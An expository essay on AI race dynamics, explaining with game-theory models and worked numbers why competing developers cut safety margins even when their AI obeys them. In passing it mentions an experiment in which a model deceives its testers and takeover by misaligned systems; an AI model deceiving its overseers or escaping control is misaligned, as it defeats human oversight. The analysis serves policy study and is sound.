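# How competition constrains well-intentioned AI developers even when their AI is aligned

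## What the claim says, and what it does not

The claim is that competition can push developers of artificial intelligence (AI) into choices that none of them would make alone, even if all of them mean well and every system does what its developer intends. Companies compete to build the most capable models, but making a model safe takes time, because people have to test it, protect it against theft and find out how someone might misuse it. A company that spends months on this work while its rivals do not will tend to fall behind. Most worry about an "AI race" stems from this trade-off between safety and speed, and much of that worry concerns systems that escape their makers' control, which the claim does not assume.

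In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, called for slower progress at the frontier of AI capability. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that the heads of several rival companies soon voiced support. Competition might be stopping them from slowing down, or they might not want it strongly enough. We need careful definitions to tell these two explanations apart.

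### The terms

An AI system is *aligned* if it does what its developer intends, and *misaligned* if it pursues aims its developer did not intend. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses nearly the same definition (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive field). The definition does not require the intention to be good, so an aligned system in the hands of someone who wants to seize power will help them do it.

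A *well-intentioned developer* wants a good outcome for the public and would rather see every developer slow down, itself included, than see them all race. It would sign a deal that held all of them to the slower pace, though without one it might be tempted to press on while the others waited. A company that prefers the general race does not qualify, even if its motives are kind. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) wrote in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that they believed many AI companies would prefer risk levels closer to what is best for society. They still analysed companies as if profit were the only motive, as a kind of worst case, which they said they did not find plausible.

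*Unmitigated competition* is rivalry with no binding agreement, common rule or shared stake that limits it. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but they rarely compete by skimping on safety. The most plausible explanation, according to Askell and colleagues, is that regulators, courts and customers make a dangerous drug very costly to its maker, which limits how far companies will cut safety to compete. Unmitigated competition has no such limit, but it is an extreme case that real industries fall short of.

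### Three claims about racing

Writers on AI races often run together three claims that need different evidence.

A separate claim is that racing makes misaligned AI more likely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give a simple version of the argument. If development runs twice as fast, researchers have half the time to use each generation of models for safety work before a more capable one replaces it.

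Another claim is that racing causes harm through misuse, theft or accident even if the AI is aligned. A system can follow its developer's intentions perfectly and still help a criminal if a hurried developer never worked out which requests it should refuse. Someone who steals a copy of the model can use it for their own purposes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reported in 2025 that most observers placed AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where only level five keeps out the best-resourced states. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) illustrates accidents with chlorofluorocarbons, which worked as intended in refrigerators and fire extinguishers but also made a hole in the ozone layer.

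Another claim is that two developers with aligned AI are still rivals. A system that serves its developer faithfully will also serve it against competitors. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes three dangers in a race between the United States and China: a rival may reach superintelligence first, the race may set off a war, or humanity may lose control of the AI. Only loss of control requires AI that disobeys. The parallel with companies is partial, because they do not go to war with each other, but the fear that a rival will get there first applies to them in much the same way.

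An experiment in which a model deceives its testers is relevant to the claim about misalignment, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the owners of two obedient models would still be in conflict.

### Developers A and B

Suppose two well-intentioned companies, A and B, are equally advanced, and each has a new model that does what its developer intends. Each can wait, spending another six months securing the model, deciding what it should refuse and giving the outside world time to prepare. Or it can race, releasing the model now and starting on the next. Neither knows the other's choice before making its own, and no contract or law binds them.

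The numbers below measure how much each developer likes each outcome, counting everything it cares about, including the public's safety and its own revenue. For most purposes, only the order of the numbers matters.

| | B waits | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A races** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Apart from the money, a well-intentioned developer may rate racing alone at 5 because it thinks itself more careful than its rival and wants its own standards to prevail. Waiting alone scores 0 because the developer loses customers to the rival and does little for the public, which gets the rival's hurried product anyway.

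If B waits, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by waiting. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by waiting. Racing is better for A whatever B does. B can reason the same way, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by waiting. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*. A promise from B to wait does not help much, because even if A believes it, A still gets more by racing.

Convincing both sides that a joint race would be bad may not be enough to stop them from racing, as an example from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum shows. The example, which concerns states more than companies, starts from payoffs of 4 for racing alone, 3 for joint restraint, 2 for a joint race and 0 for restraint alone. They argue that the dangers of a joint race should lower its value from 2 to 1. Each side still does better by racing whatever the other does, because 4 beats 3 and 1 beats 0. This changes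 only when they also lower the reward for racing alone from 4 to 3, on the grounds that a lead may be hard to build and easy to steal. Even then, racing is never worse than restraint. The reward for racing alone has to fall below 3 before a side does better by holding back when the other does.

The 5 could become a 2 if A and B came to think that a lead won by rushing would not last, or that even one rushed release carries a serious chance of disaster.

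| | B waits | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 2 |
| **A races** | A gets 2, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

A now does better by waiting if B waits (3 against 2), but still does better by racing if B races (1 against 0). This is a *stag hunt*, named after a story about hunters who can bring down a stag together but will settle for a hare if they doubt that the others will stay at their posts. The game has two stable outcomes, both waiting or both racing, because in either one neither side can do better by changing only its own choice.

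In the stag hunt, A's best choice depends on how likely A thinks B is to wait. If A puts that probability at *p*, waiting is worth 3*p* to A and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = *p* + 1, so waiting is better when *p* is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, waiting is worth 3*p* and racing is worth 4*p* + 1, so racing is better however confident A is that B will wait. A and B can therefore reach mutual waiting in the stag hunt through assurance about each other, without fines or a change in their goals. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) call this game a trust dilemma and think it describes a superpower race better than the prisoner's dilemma does. They note that verification can work without altering any payoff, since it lets each side see whether the other has kept its word. But if A and B each become convinced that the other will race, both will race.

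It is debatable which of the two games real developers are playing, and the answer may change. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states and find that the same contest can take either form, depending on how bad the players believe a loss of control would be. If they think it would be bad enough, each side waits even when the other races. Fudenberg and Koh reach a related result for two profit-maximising firms. Only racing is stable when the risk of disaster is low, only pacing (holding capability back so that safety can keep up) is stable when the risk is high, and either can be stable in between. Companies also compete again with every new model, and Askell and colleagues point out that the prospect of retaliation can make a repeated prisoner's dilemma look more like a stag hunt.

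### When a developer is trapped

Executives sometimes explain that competition leaves them no choice. That explanation holds only if each developer prefers joint restraint to a joint race, neither gains by holding back alone, and both know this. A and B meet these conditions in either game if they have ended up racing. Askell and colleagues define a collective action problem in much the same way, deliberately loosening an older definition. The older definition requires holding back to be the worse choice *regardless* of what others do, which is true only in the prisoner's dilemma. Theirs requires only that it be worse given what each expects the others to do.

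Each condition can fail. Developers may prefer to race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which two players who both choose the unsafe option get 2 points each per round, and two who both choose the safe one get 1. Game theorists call this ordering *Deadlock*, and neither player in it has reason to complain. The game becomes a dilemma only when accumulated risk is included. Over the whole game, two safe players can each expect 59 points, while two unsafe players can each expect 68 points multiplied by the chance that their own risk-taking does not wipe them out. These are equal when the risk is about 13%. In that game, players who put the risk at 5% and race are doing what they want, but players who put it at 20% would rather everyone held back, and may be trapped. Two observers could therefore agree on everything the real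 companies do and still disagree about whether competition traps them, because they disagree about how large the companies believe the risk is. The objection that developers race because they find the risk acceptable is strongest on this point.

A developer that waits alone may also lose less than it fears. Askell and colleagues concede that late entrants often do better than pioneers because they can learn from the pioneers' research and mistakes. If that held for AI, the 0 in the tables would be too low, and a developer that waited would lose little. A may also be racing only because it wrongly believes that B would never slow down, and better information should correct that mistake.

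Nor does the public always lose when companies are trapped. Firms in a price war satisfy all three conditions, and their customers are delighted.

The difference is in who bears the harm. An *externality* is a harm or benefit that falls on people who neither make nor buy a product, such as a pedestrian hit by a car with faulty brakes. Companies tend to spend too little on preventing such harms because someone else bears them, and a company that spends more can lose business to its rivals. AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from destructive multi-agent dynamics* ("x-risk" is existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future) gives the example of a producer that gives up a cheap and dangerous pesticide, loses its business to one that keeps using it, and leaves nobody better off. Many harms from AI are externalities too. For example, people who never bought a facial recognition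 system can still lose their privacy to it. Well-intentioned developers count at least some of the harm to outsiders as their own, which is a large part of why A and B put a joint race at 1 and joint restraint at 3. Developers indifferent to outsiders might well be in Deadlock, and only the public would lose.

### If both systems obey perfectly

If A's and B's systems obey and keep obeying, other risks remain. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five ways in which advanced AI could lead to catastrophe (at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad). Alignment on its own removes only one, a takeover by misaligned systems. The other four are the misuse of aligned AI, a war to stop a rival from developing advanced AI first, an accumulation of disruptions that ends in social collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to systems that each do as their owners wish. They accept that obedient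 AI could help reduce all four. They also suspect that reducing some of these risks increases others. For example, learning that AI will not take over might make catastrophic misuse more likely.

The existence of these dangers is much clearer than their size. AI Impacts knows of no case in which destructive competition has led to an outcome bad enough to threaten humanity, and adds that AI might lessen such competition, for instance by giving rivals better information about who is ahead.

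A and B still face several smaller problems even though their AI is aligned. If a developer rushes its safeguards, customers or people who steal its model can misuse it, however obedient the model is. Each developer also has reason to fear what the other will do with a lead, even if the other's assurances are sincere. A few people inside each company control its AI, and Katzke and Futerman argue that a perfectly controlled superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) would give such a group a decisive advantage over its own country and make a coup far more likely to succeed. And if B speeds up by letting its AI take over checks that employees used to do, A will feel some pressure to do the same, even if its own AI has always obeyed.

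## How rivalry shrinks the safety margin

Developers A and B could only wait or race, but real companies choose how careful to be. They decide how many weeks to test a model, how well to guard it against theft and how much it may do without a person's approval. In three theoretical models of that choice, which appeared between 2013 and 2026, rivalry leads developers to take more risk. This result follows from assumptions about what developers want and know, so it is only as reliable as those assumptions.

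### How much safety a lead can buy

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its project succeeds rather than causing a disaster.

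Every team rates its own success at 1, a disaster caused by any team at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's *enmity* toward its rivals. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Enmity can come from distrust of a rival's plans as well as from hatred.

Suppose A is ahead of B by *d*, and both know it. If A chooses a safety level of *s*, B can finish first only by dropping its own safety below *s* − *d*. B's project would then succeed with a probability of just under *s* − *d*, which is also what overtaking is worth to B. If B stays behind, A's project succeeds with probability *s*, and B gets *s*(1 − *e*). B therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

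*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − *d*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *d*/*e*.

A wants to win with as much safety as possible, because a safer win is worth more to it. It chooses *d*/*e*, or 1 if *d*/*e* is larger than 1. With a lead of 0.3, this gives:

| Enmity | A's safety level | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0% |

When enmity is 0.5, B gets 0.3 if it stays behind (0.6 × 0.5) and just under 0.3 if it overtakes (0.6 − 0.3), so it stays behind and A wins. But A still accepts a 40% chance of disaster, because any further precaution would tempt B to overtake with an even less safe system. A would choose a safety level of 1 if it had no rival, so B makes the outcome much more dangerous even though it never takes the lead.

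Under the formula, if A and B are exactly level, *d* is 0, and the winner takes no precautions unless enmity is also 0. Even two developers that barely mind which of them wins would keep cutting precautions to get ahead of each other until they had none left, because the slightest advantage in score guarantees victory.

In a preliminary draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) call that assumption extreme. A developer might pull ahead by buying more computing power or by finding a better algorithm, and nobody can predict which approach will succeed. They therefore add a parameter called *decisiveness*, which is how much a small advantage in performance raises the chance of winning. The race in Armstrong and colleagues' model is the limiting case, with infinite decisiveness. For most parameter values in Emery, Park and Trager's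 two-player model, a less decisive race is at least as safe as a more decisive one, because cutting corners does less to improve a developer's chance of winning.

They also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster, which has the opposite effect. A developer that is behind tends to take fewer precautions than the leader, so the risk is higher if its system can do harm too. And if overall safety depends on what both developers spend, each has some reason to leave the spending to the other. Emery and colleagues find that enmity does the most damage in a decisive race where the loser's system is also dangerous.

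### What rivals know about each other

A and B knew exactly how far apart they were. Armstrong and colleagues compare this with two other cases, one in which each team knows only its own capability and one in which no team knows even that. The last case is plausible because a company may know how many researchers and chips it has but not how hard the remaining problems are, and so not how close it is to solving them.

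To work out the average risk, they draw each team's capability at random from a range that starts at 0. A wide range means that skill matters a lot and that a team gains little by skimping on precautions. For a range from 0 to 2 and an enmity of 1, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
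| **Two teams** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Five teams** | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In a race between two teams, knowing where they stand makes a safe race dangerous. A team that knows nothing about its position already has an even chance of winning, and cutting corners on safety would endanger a victory it might have had anyway. If it learns that its rival is close behind, it can no longer be as cautious without risking its lead.

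The abstract of *Racing to the Precipice* presents this as a general result, but the paper contains exceptions. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and a capability range from 0 to 0.5, the risk is 78% if each team knows only its own capability and 67% if both teams know both capabilities. Full information lowers the risk here because a team that knows it is far ahead no longer has to guess how close its rival is.

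Publishing capabilities can show developers that they are far apart, in which case they compete less, or that they are close, in which case they may race harder. Emery and colleagues find that the reassurance of a wide gap matters more when luck plays a larger part in the race. In a very decisive race, where luck plays little part, the harm from discovering a close rival outweighs that reassurance, as Armstrong and colleagues found. In less decisive races, public knowledge is often safer than private knowledge, because all developers except those in a close contest spend more on safety. When capabilities are secret, each developer has to allow for the possibility that the other is close.

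It is hard to say whether companies should tell each other how far along they are. That depends on how decisive a small lead is, which nobody has measured for AI, and on how large the gaps between companies turn out to be. A and B are equally advanced, and learning this would be bad for safety.

### How many rivals there are

Adding teams raised the risk in every column of the table. In the case where everyone knows everything, risk rises because the lead gets narrower, which leaves the best team less room for safety. With capabilities between 0 and 2, the average gap between the best team and the runner-up is 0.67 when there are two teams and 0.33 when there are five.

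Armstrong and colleagues find one case in which adding teams lowers the risk, when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. With an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 6, the risk falls from about 2% with two teams to about 0.5% with five.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that each divide limited resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while putting more into safety lowers the risk of what they call doom but delays AGI. They find that when more firms share the same total resources, the industry as a whole puts more into speed, and AGI is more likely to end in doom when it arrives.

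A plausible explanation is that moving faster raises a firm's chance of winning and lowers its rivals', whereas its spending on safety protects everyone, including those rivals. The more rivals there are, the smaller the firm's share of that protection.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also identify a critical market size. A firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI if the market is smaller than this, but firms keep racing in larger markets even though they should expect to lose by achieving it.

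An example with invented numbers shows how this can be rational. Suppose a firm gains 10 if it builds AGI safely, every firm loses 10 if doom occurs, and a world without AGI is worth 0. If competition has pushed the risk of doom to 30%, winning is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. If more firms join and the risk rises to 60%, winning is worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 = −2, and every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI. But a firm that loses the race still bears the risk of doom and has no chance of the gain, so losing is worth −0.6 × 10 = −6. If AGI is coming anyway, each firm would therefore rather win. The critical market size in this example is the number of firms at which the risk passes 50%.

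Dziuda gives the same reason in an account of the research from UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school. Firms race because others do, and a catastrophe would affect them whether or not they took part. That could explain why some heads of AI companies warn about the technology while spending billions on it. Such a company could also be sincere in calling for regulation, since a rule that slowed everyone would relieve the pressure to keep pace.

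The same cutoff matters when firms gain or lose computing power. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. With few firms, they can also make it safer, because each firm can put more into both safety and speed. When the number of firms exceeds the cutoff, more resources make AGI more dangerous. A limit on computing power could therefore reduce safety in an industry with few firms and improve it in a crowded one.

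It is hard to tell which side of the cutoff an industry is on. If each firm in the example lost 100 from doom instead of 10, winning would have a negative value once the risk passed about 9%. Two executives who agreed on the probability of doom but not on how bad it would be could therefore disagree about whether their companies had any reason to want AGI.

The argument for racing at a loss also weakens if one firm's withdrawal makes the race safer. Suppose only two firms remain, with equal chances of winning and a 60% risk of doom. Racing is worth −4 to each, the average of −2 for winning and −6 for losing. If one firm withdrew and the other carried on at the same risk, the firm that withdrew would get −6. But if the remaining firm slowed down and the risk fell to 30%, the firm that withdrew would get −3, so withdrawing would be better than racing. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues themselves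 expect rivals to slow down when a firm credibly commits to more caution.

Some haste would remain even without rivals. *Prizes, Shared Hazard* separates the forces in a race into discounting, the harm that one developer's risk does to others, and the contest itself. Discounting means that a developer values a benefit less the longer it has to wait for it, which would tempt even a monopolist to hurry.

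Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, had earlier reached the opposite conclusion about extra rivals. In that model, two players are usually the worst case, and each further player makes the race less reckless. Each player chooses how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but a catastrophe follows if any player loosens them past an unknown threshold.

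The overall risk therefore depends only on the player with the loosest restrictions. Any player more careful than that one makes nobody safer and reduces its own chance of winning, so it loosens its restrictions too. All players end up with equally loose restrictions, at a level that depends on whichever of them cares most about winning. A group of careful developers with one reckless rival would gain nothing from their care.

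More players help because each gains less by loosening its restrictions slightly. If one of *N* equal players does so, its chance of winning rises in proportion to (*N* − 1)/*N*², which is 0.25 with two players and 0.16 with five. A larger field also reduces each player's fear of catastrophe, because it is less likely to have a prize to lose, but it would still lose everything else it values. Under Polborn's formula, two players are the worst case as long as even the most reckless of them values victory less than it fears catastrophe.

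These results conflict because the models differ in what a newcomer changes. In the 2026 model, a newcomer spreads the same resources over more firms. In Polborn's model, it brings its own technology, and the only drawback of restrictions is lost strength. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, it mainly narrows the gap between the leading developers. Real entrants to the AI industry probably do some of each, since they compete for the same chips and researchers but also attract new money. It is therefore uncertain whether a merger between two developers would make a race safer. In all of these models, though, going from one developer to two is dangerous.

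### When the size of the disaster stops mattering

Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that the prospect of a disaster, however large, would not frighten developers into waiting if the disaster would hit everyone equally.

Two players are each ready to deploy AGI. Deployment costs *I*. With probability *π* the AGI is safe and brings its owner *V*. Otherwise both players lose *D*. If the winner takes everything, their expected payoffs are:

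- The player that deploys first gets *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*.
- The other player gets −(1 − *π*)*D*.

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − *π*)*D*, appears in both lines, so it cancels out when they are compared. Going first is better than coming second whenever *πV* is greater than *I*. If the loser would receive a share *S* of the value, going first is better when *V* is greater than *I*/((1 − 2*S*)*π*), which still does not contain *D*.

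As an example, let the AGI be worth 30, let deployment cost 10, and let the probability of safety be 80%:

| Loss in a disaster | Deploy first | Rival deploys first | Advantage of going first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −6 | −20 | 14 |
| 1,000 | −186 | −200 | 14 |

Going first has a negative expected value in both rows, but it is better by 14 than letting the rival go first. Tan calls the range of values of *V* for which this happens the *suicide region*. With a loss of 100, it runs from 12.5 to 37.5. With a loss of 1,000, it runs from 12.5 to 262.5. A larger disaster does not make either player more willing to wait, but it does widen the range in which both deploy against their own interest. (Tan's formula for the width of the region has its sign reversed, though the conclusion is correct.)

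The table leaves out the possibility that nobody deploys. If both players held back, each would get 0, which both would prefer to −6. The disaster cancels out only because Tan compares deploying with letting an equally unsafe rival deploy.

Suppose instead that a player thinks its rival will deploy with probability *q* if it waits. With a possible loss of 100, waiting is worth −20*q* and deploying is worth −6, so deploying is better only if *q* is above 30%. With a possible loss of 1,000, waiting is worth −200*q* and deploying is worth −186, so deploying is better only if *q* is above 93%. The size of the disaster now matters, because the worse it is, the more certain a player has to be that its rival will deploy for deploying to be the better choice.

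Tan accepts that a large enough shared danger can support restraint before a race begins, as Abraham, Kavner and Moon found in an earlier model. His own model describes a race already under way, in which each side assumes the other will accelerate. Some developers may think this way, but the result depends on their belief about the rival, which evidence could change.

Tan compares the AGI race with nuclear deterrence. The prospect of a devastating war makes a country less willing to strike first, because it survives if it holds back. Tan assumes that holding back in the AGI race offers no such protection. The two situations would look more similar if A's restraint made B's restraint more likely.

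Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, model two firms that respond to each other in this way. Each keeps advancing until it chooses to stop for good, and the danger ends once both have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and both know that the other is rational, they race no further than a certain point, which comes sooner the more dangerous further progress is. A firm can stop there knowing that its rival will see this and find it best to stop too. But if news of a stop travels very slowly, both firms may race until disaster strikes.

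Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that a firm may also wait so that it can learn from what goes wrong when its rival deploys first. Competition therefore sometimes delays deployment longer than is best for the firms jointly. They also find that premature deployment becomes more likely as the firms' technologies become more alike. In Tan's model, a player can't learn from its rival's deployment because the first deployment ends the game.

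Tan's argument about cancellation leads him to doubt that a limited accident, or *warning shot*, would stop the race, though many people hope it would persuade developers to cooperate before something worse happened. In his model, the players learn from such an accident that *D* is larger than they thought, but *D* has no effect on when they deploy. The accident might even lead them to deploy sooner if each thinks its own system is safer than the other's. He expects a warning shot to help only if it leads governments or companies to change the payoffs, for instance by penalizing whoever deploys an unsafe system.

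But an accident could also teach developers that their systems are less safe than they thought, which would change the decision in Tan's own equations. With a cost of 10 and an 80% chance of safety, a player wants to go first if AGI is worth more than 12.5. If an accident lowered its estimate of safety to 40%, the threshold would rise to 25, so an AGI worth 20 would be worth racing for before the accident but not after it. An accident could also convince each developer that the other had become more cautious. The case for expecting little from small disasters is therefore weaker than Tan suggests, though he has good reason to doubt that fear of a larger disaster would be enough.

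### Disasters that aligned AI can cause

All three models came out of concern about AI that escapes human control, but their mathematics doesn't depend on what causes a disaster, so they can also apply to developers whose AI is aligned.

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a disaster must become less likely as the winner takes more precautions, and it must leave every team with nothing. A disaster involving an obedient system could meet both conditions if, for example, someone stole the system from a hurried developer and used it to start a pandemic. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the same model, notes that the disaster in the original model was existential, but that firms may also fear one that damages the wider economy.

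Other writers on AI races interpret disaster broadly too. Emery and colleagues mention both AI with the wrong objectives and people who would use advanced AI to harm others. Fudenberg and Koh give the example of a technology that lets someone build a deadly synthetic pathogen. Polborn's catastrophe could be the rapid loss of most traditional jobs, which AI could cause while doing exactly what its owners wanted.

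The assumption that only the winner's precautions matter is less plausible for theft and misuse, because a thief can steal from whichever developer has the weakest security. The version by Emery and colleagues, in which a laggard also contributes to the risk, therefore describes theft better than the original does. This also makes the problem harder, because the leader cannot make everyone safe just by being careful itself.

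Developers have less reason to be careful about smaller disasters. Most misuse would leave the company responsible in business, with much of its revenue intact. In the earlier example with a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, suppose the winner kept a tenth of the prize even after a disaster. B would then have more to gain from overtaking with an unsafe system, and the highest safety level A could choose without giving B a reason to do so would be only 0.425. The risk would rise from 40% to 57.5%. The original assumption that everyone loses everything is therefore optimistic, because it gives developers the strongest possible reason to be careful. A well-intentioned developer's concern for outsiders would make up for some of the lost incentive.

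Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' explanation of why firms race at a loss is harder to adapt to aligned AI. It depends on doom harming a firm outside the race as much as the firms inside it. In the example with a 60% risk, winning was worth −2 and losing was worth −6. If the harm fell only on the winner, perhaps through lawsuits after criminals had used its model, a firm that stayed out would get 0 and have no reason to race. Aligned AI can therefore lead firms to race at a loss only if it is misused on a scale that harms the whole industry.

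Tan writes about misalignment, and *π* in his model is the probability that an AGI is aligned. But the loss cancels out as long as it is the same for both players, whichever of them deploys. One of his examples of a warning shot is a case of misuse, in which an attacker uses publicly available models to create a pathogen. If the loss fell mostly on the company that deployed the system, it would no longer cancel out, and fear of it would delay deployment.

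### Does safety sell?

The simplest objection is that customers want safe products. A company will not hand its accounts to an AI system that deletes files or leaks secrets, so a developer that skimps on safety may lose sales. A commenter in *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the model by Armstrong and colleagues, suggests that teams will have to be safe in at least some respects for their AI to be effective in the real world. If every precaution were needed for effectiveness, there would be no trade-off for competition to worsen.

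The model can accommodate the objection with a small change. In the original, each unit of safety lowers a developer's score by one unit. Suppose that customers' preference for safe products offsets half of that loss. B then has to cut twice as much safety to overtake, and A can maintain a safety level of 2*d*/*e*. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the risk falls from 70% to 40%. If customers offset 70% of the loss, the risk would fall to zero. The danger can therefore disappear even when safety still lowers the score somewhat, at least if the leader has a comfortable lead. If A and B are level, though, even a small remaining loss brings the risk back to 100%, because of the same knife-edge result as before.

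The safety margin depends largely on which precautions customers will pay for. They have reason to pay for reliability and data protection, because they notice when a system is unreliable and suffer if it leaks their data. They have much less reason to pay for security that would keep out a foreign intelligence service, or for tests of whether the model could help a stranger make a weapon, because the harm these prevent would mostly fall on other people.

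Some precautions also make the product worse. Polborn's main example of a restriction is a limit on what an AI may do independently, but customers often buy an AI agent for that independence. A developer that requires a person to approve each step is selling a slower agent. Many customers will prefer a competitor's less restricted agent unless they have already had a bad experience with one.

The objection is strongest for ordinary product failures, where a developer protects its reputation by protecting its customers. Competition may even improve safety in these cases. The objection is weaker for rare disasters and harm to outsiders, which are the cases the models describe. A developer could therefore improve the kinds of safety its customers notice while cutting back on the kinds they don't, with no sign of the problem in its sales figures.

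## Why good intentions do not remove the pressure

Two developers who care deeply about the public might still keep racing. Sharpe's *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* (2025), an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a common explanation. Everyone may privately dislike the race, but nobody wants to urge caution while others surge ahead. Matthew Barnett disputed this in a comment in May 2025. Another commenter replied with an argument about how developers count risk, which explains how someone can sincerely fear a disaster and still make it more likely.

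### Adding a little to a rival's risk

Suppose developer B will build AGI whatever developer A does, and B's system will carry a 10% risk of disaster. A cannot remove that risk by staying out. If A joins the race with a system that carries a 12% risk, it will tend to hold itself responsible for only the two percentage points above the risk the world would face anyway. That increase may seem acceptable in exchange for a better chance of winning. B can then reason the same way, with 12% as its baseline.

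To put numbers on this, let *w* be A's chance of winning, and let *a* and *b* be the risks of disaster if A or B wins. As in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, A rates its own safe win at 1, any disaster at 0 and a safe win by B at 1 − *e*, where *e* is A's enmity. A's prospects are then worth

*w*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *w*)(1 − *b*)(1 − *e*).

In an even race where both systems carry a 10% risk and enmity is 0.5, winning is worth 0.9 to A and losing is worth 0.45. One more percentage point of win chance therefore raises A's expected payoff by 0.0045. One more point of risk lowers it by 0.005, because A's risk matters only if A wins, which happens half the time. A therefore benefits as long as it adds less than 0.9 points of risk for each point of win chance (0.0045 ÷ 0.005). Members of the public who don't mind which company wins would not want A to add any risk.

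Now suppose that skipping some tests adds one point of risk and two points of win chance. A is paying half a point of risk per point of win chance, well under its limit of 0.9, so it skips them. B does the same, which brings the race back to even and leaves both systems more dangerous. Each can then repeat the calculation from the new level:

| Risk that each system carries | Most risk worth adding per point of win chance |
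|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 |
| 30% | 0.7 |
| 50% | 0.5 |

They stop at 50% risk, where the limit has fallen to the amount of risk they are taking for each extra point of win chance. Each small step made sense to the developer that took it, but by its own reckoning A's prospects have dropped from 0.675 to 0.375, and so have B's. If one point of risk had added only one point of win chance, the risk per point would have been above the limit from the start, and neither developer would have added any. How far the process goes therefore depends on how much speed a developer gains by skipping precautions, which probably varies a lot from one precaution to another.

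A developer without enmity can end up in the same position if it distrusts its rival. Suppose A's enmity is 0, so it would be just as happy for B to win safely, but A believes that B's system carries a 30% risk. Winning is now worth 0.9 to A and losing is worth 0.7. A gains if it adds less than 0.4 percentage points of risk for each percentage point it adds to its chance of winning.

Suppose developers A and B are equally likely to win the race, and A believes that its own system carries a 10% risk of disaster and B's carries 30%. A can raise its chance of winning to 60% by accepting a 13% risk from its own system. By A's estimate, this lowers the overall risk from 20% to 19.8%, so A believes it is making the world slightly safer. If B thinks the same about A, it will do the same. But if both systems really carried a 10% risk to begin with, both now carry 13% and the race is still even, so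 the developers' attempts to lower the overall risk have raised it from 10% to 13%.

Good intentions do not help here, because concern for the public makes A want to beat a rival it considers careless. A may be right about B. If B's system does carry a 30% risk, the public should also want A to win. But A and B cannot both be the more careful one, and people tend to judge their own precautions more favorably than a competitor's. The commenter expected this bias to play a part, and also expected the least worried developer to do much of the damage. A company that sincerely thinks the danger is tiny will take few precautions, which gives the worried companies a real reason to finish first.

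The two versions call for different remedies. In the version with distrust, A would no longer have a reason to add risk if it could inspect B's work and see that the risk was only 10%. Inspection would change nothing in the version with enmity, because A already knows B's risk.

A well-intentioned leader may even conclude that slowing down would do harm. Carl Shulman, a co-author of the Armstrong model, made a similar argument about countries in the comments on Sharpe's essay. He argued that if the United States slowed down alone, its lead over China would shrink, leaving less slack for safety work when the most dangerous systems arrived. Another commenter, Larks, replied that China might then gain an even larger lead and more slack than anyone had before, relax because it felt less pressure, or slow down because it had been copying American models. Shulman thought the first two outcomes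 were less likely. He saw some truth in the third but still expected the gap to close.

The same reasoning applies to a company that wants to use its lead for safety work later. It has a sincere reason to keep racing now, but that reason has no natural end date, because at every stage the company can say that the most dangerous systems are still to come and that it should save its lead for them.

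### Companies that began with distrust

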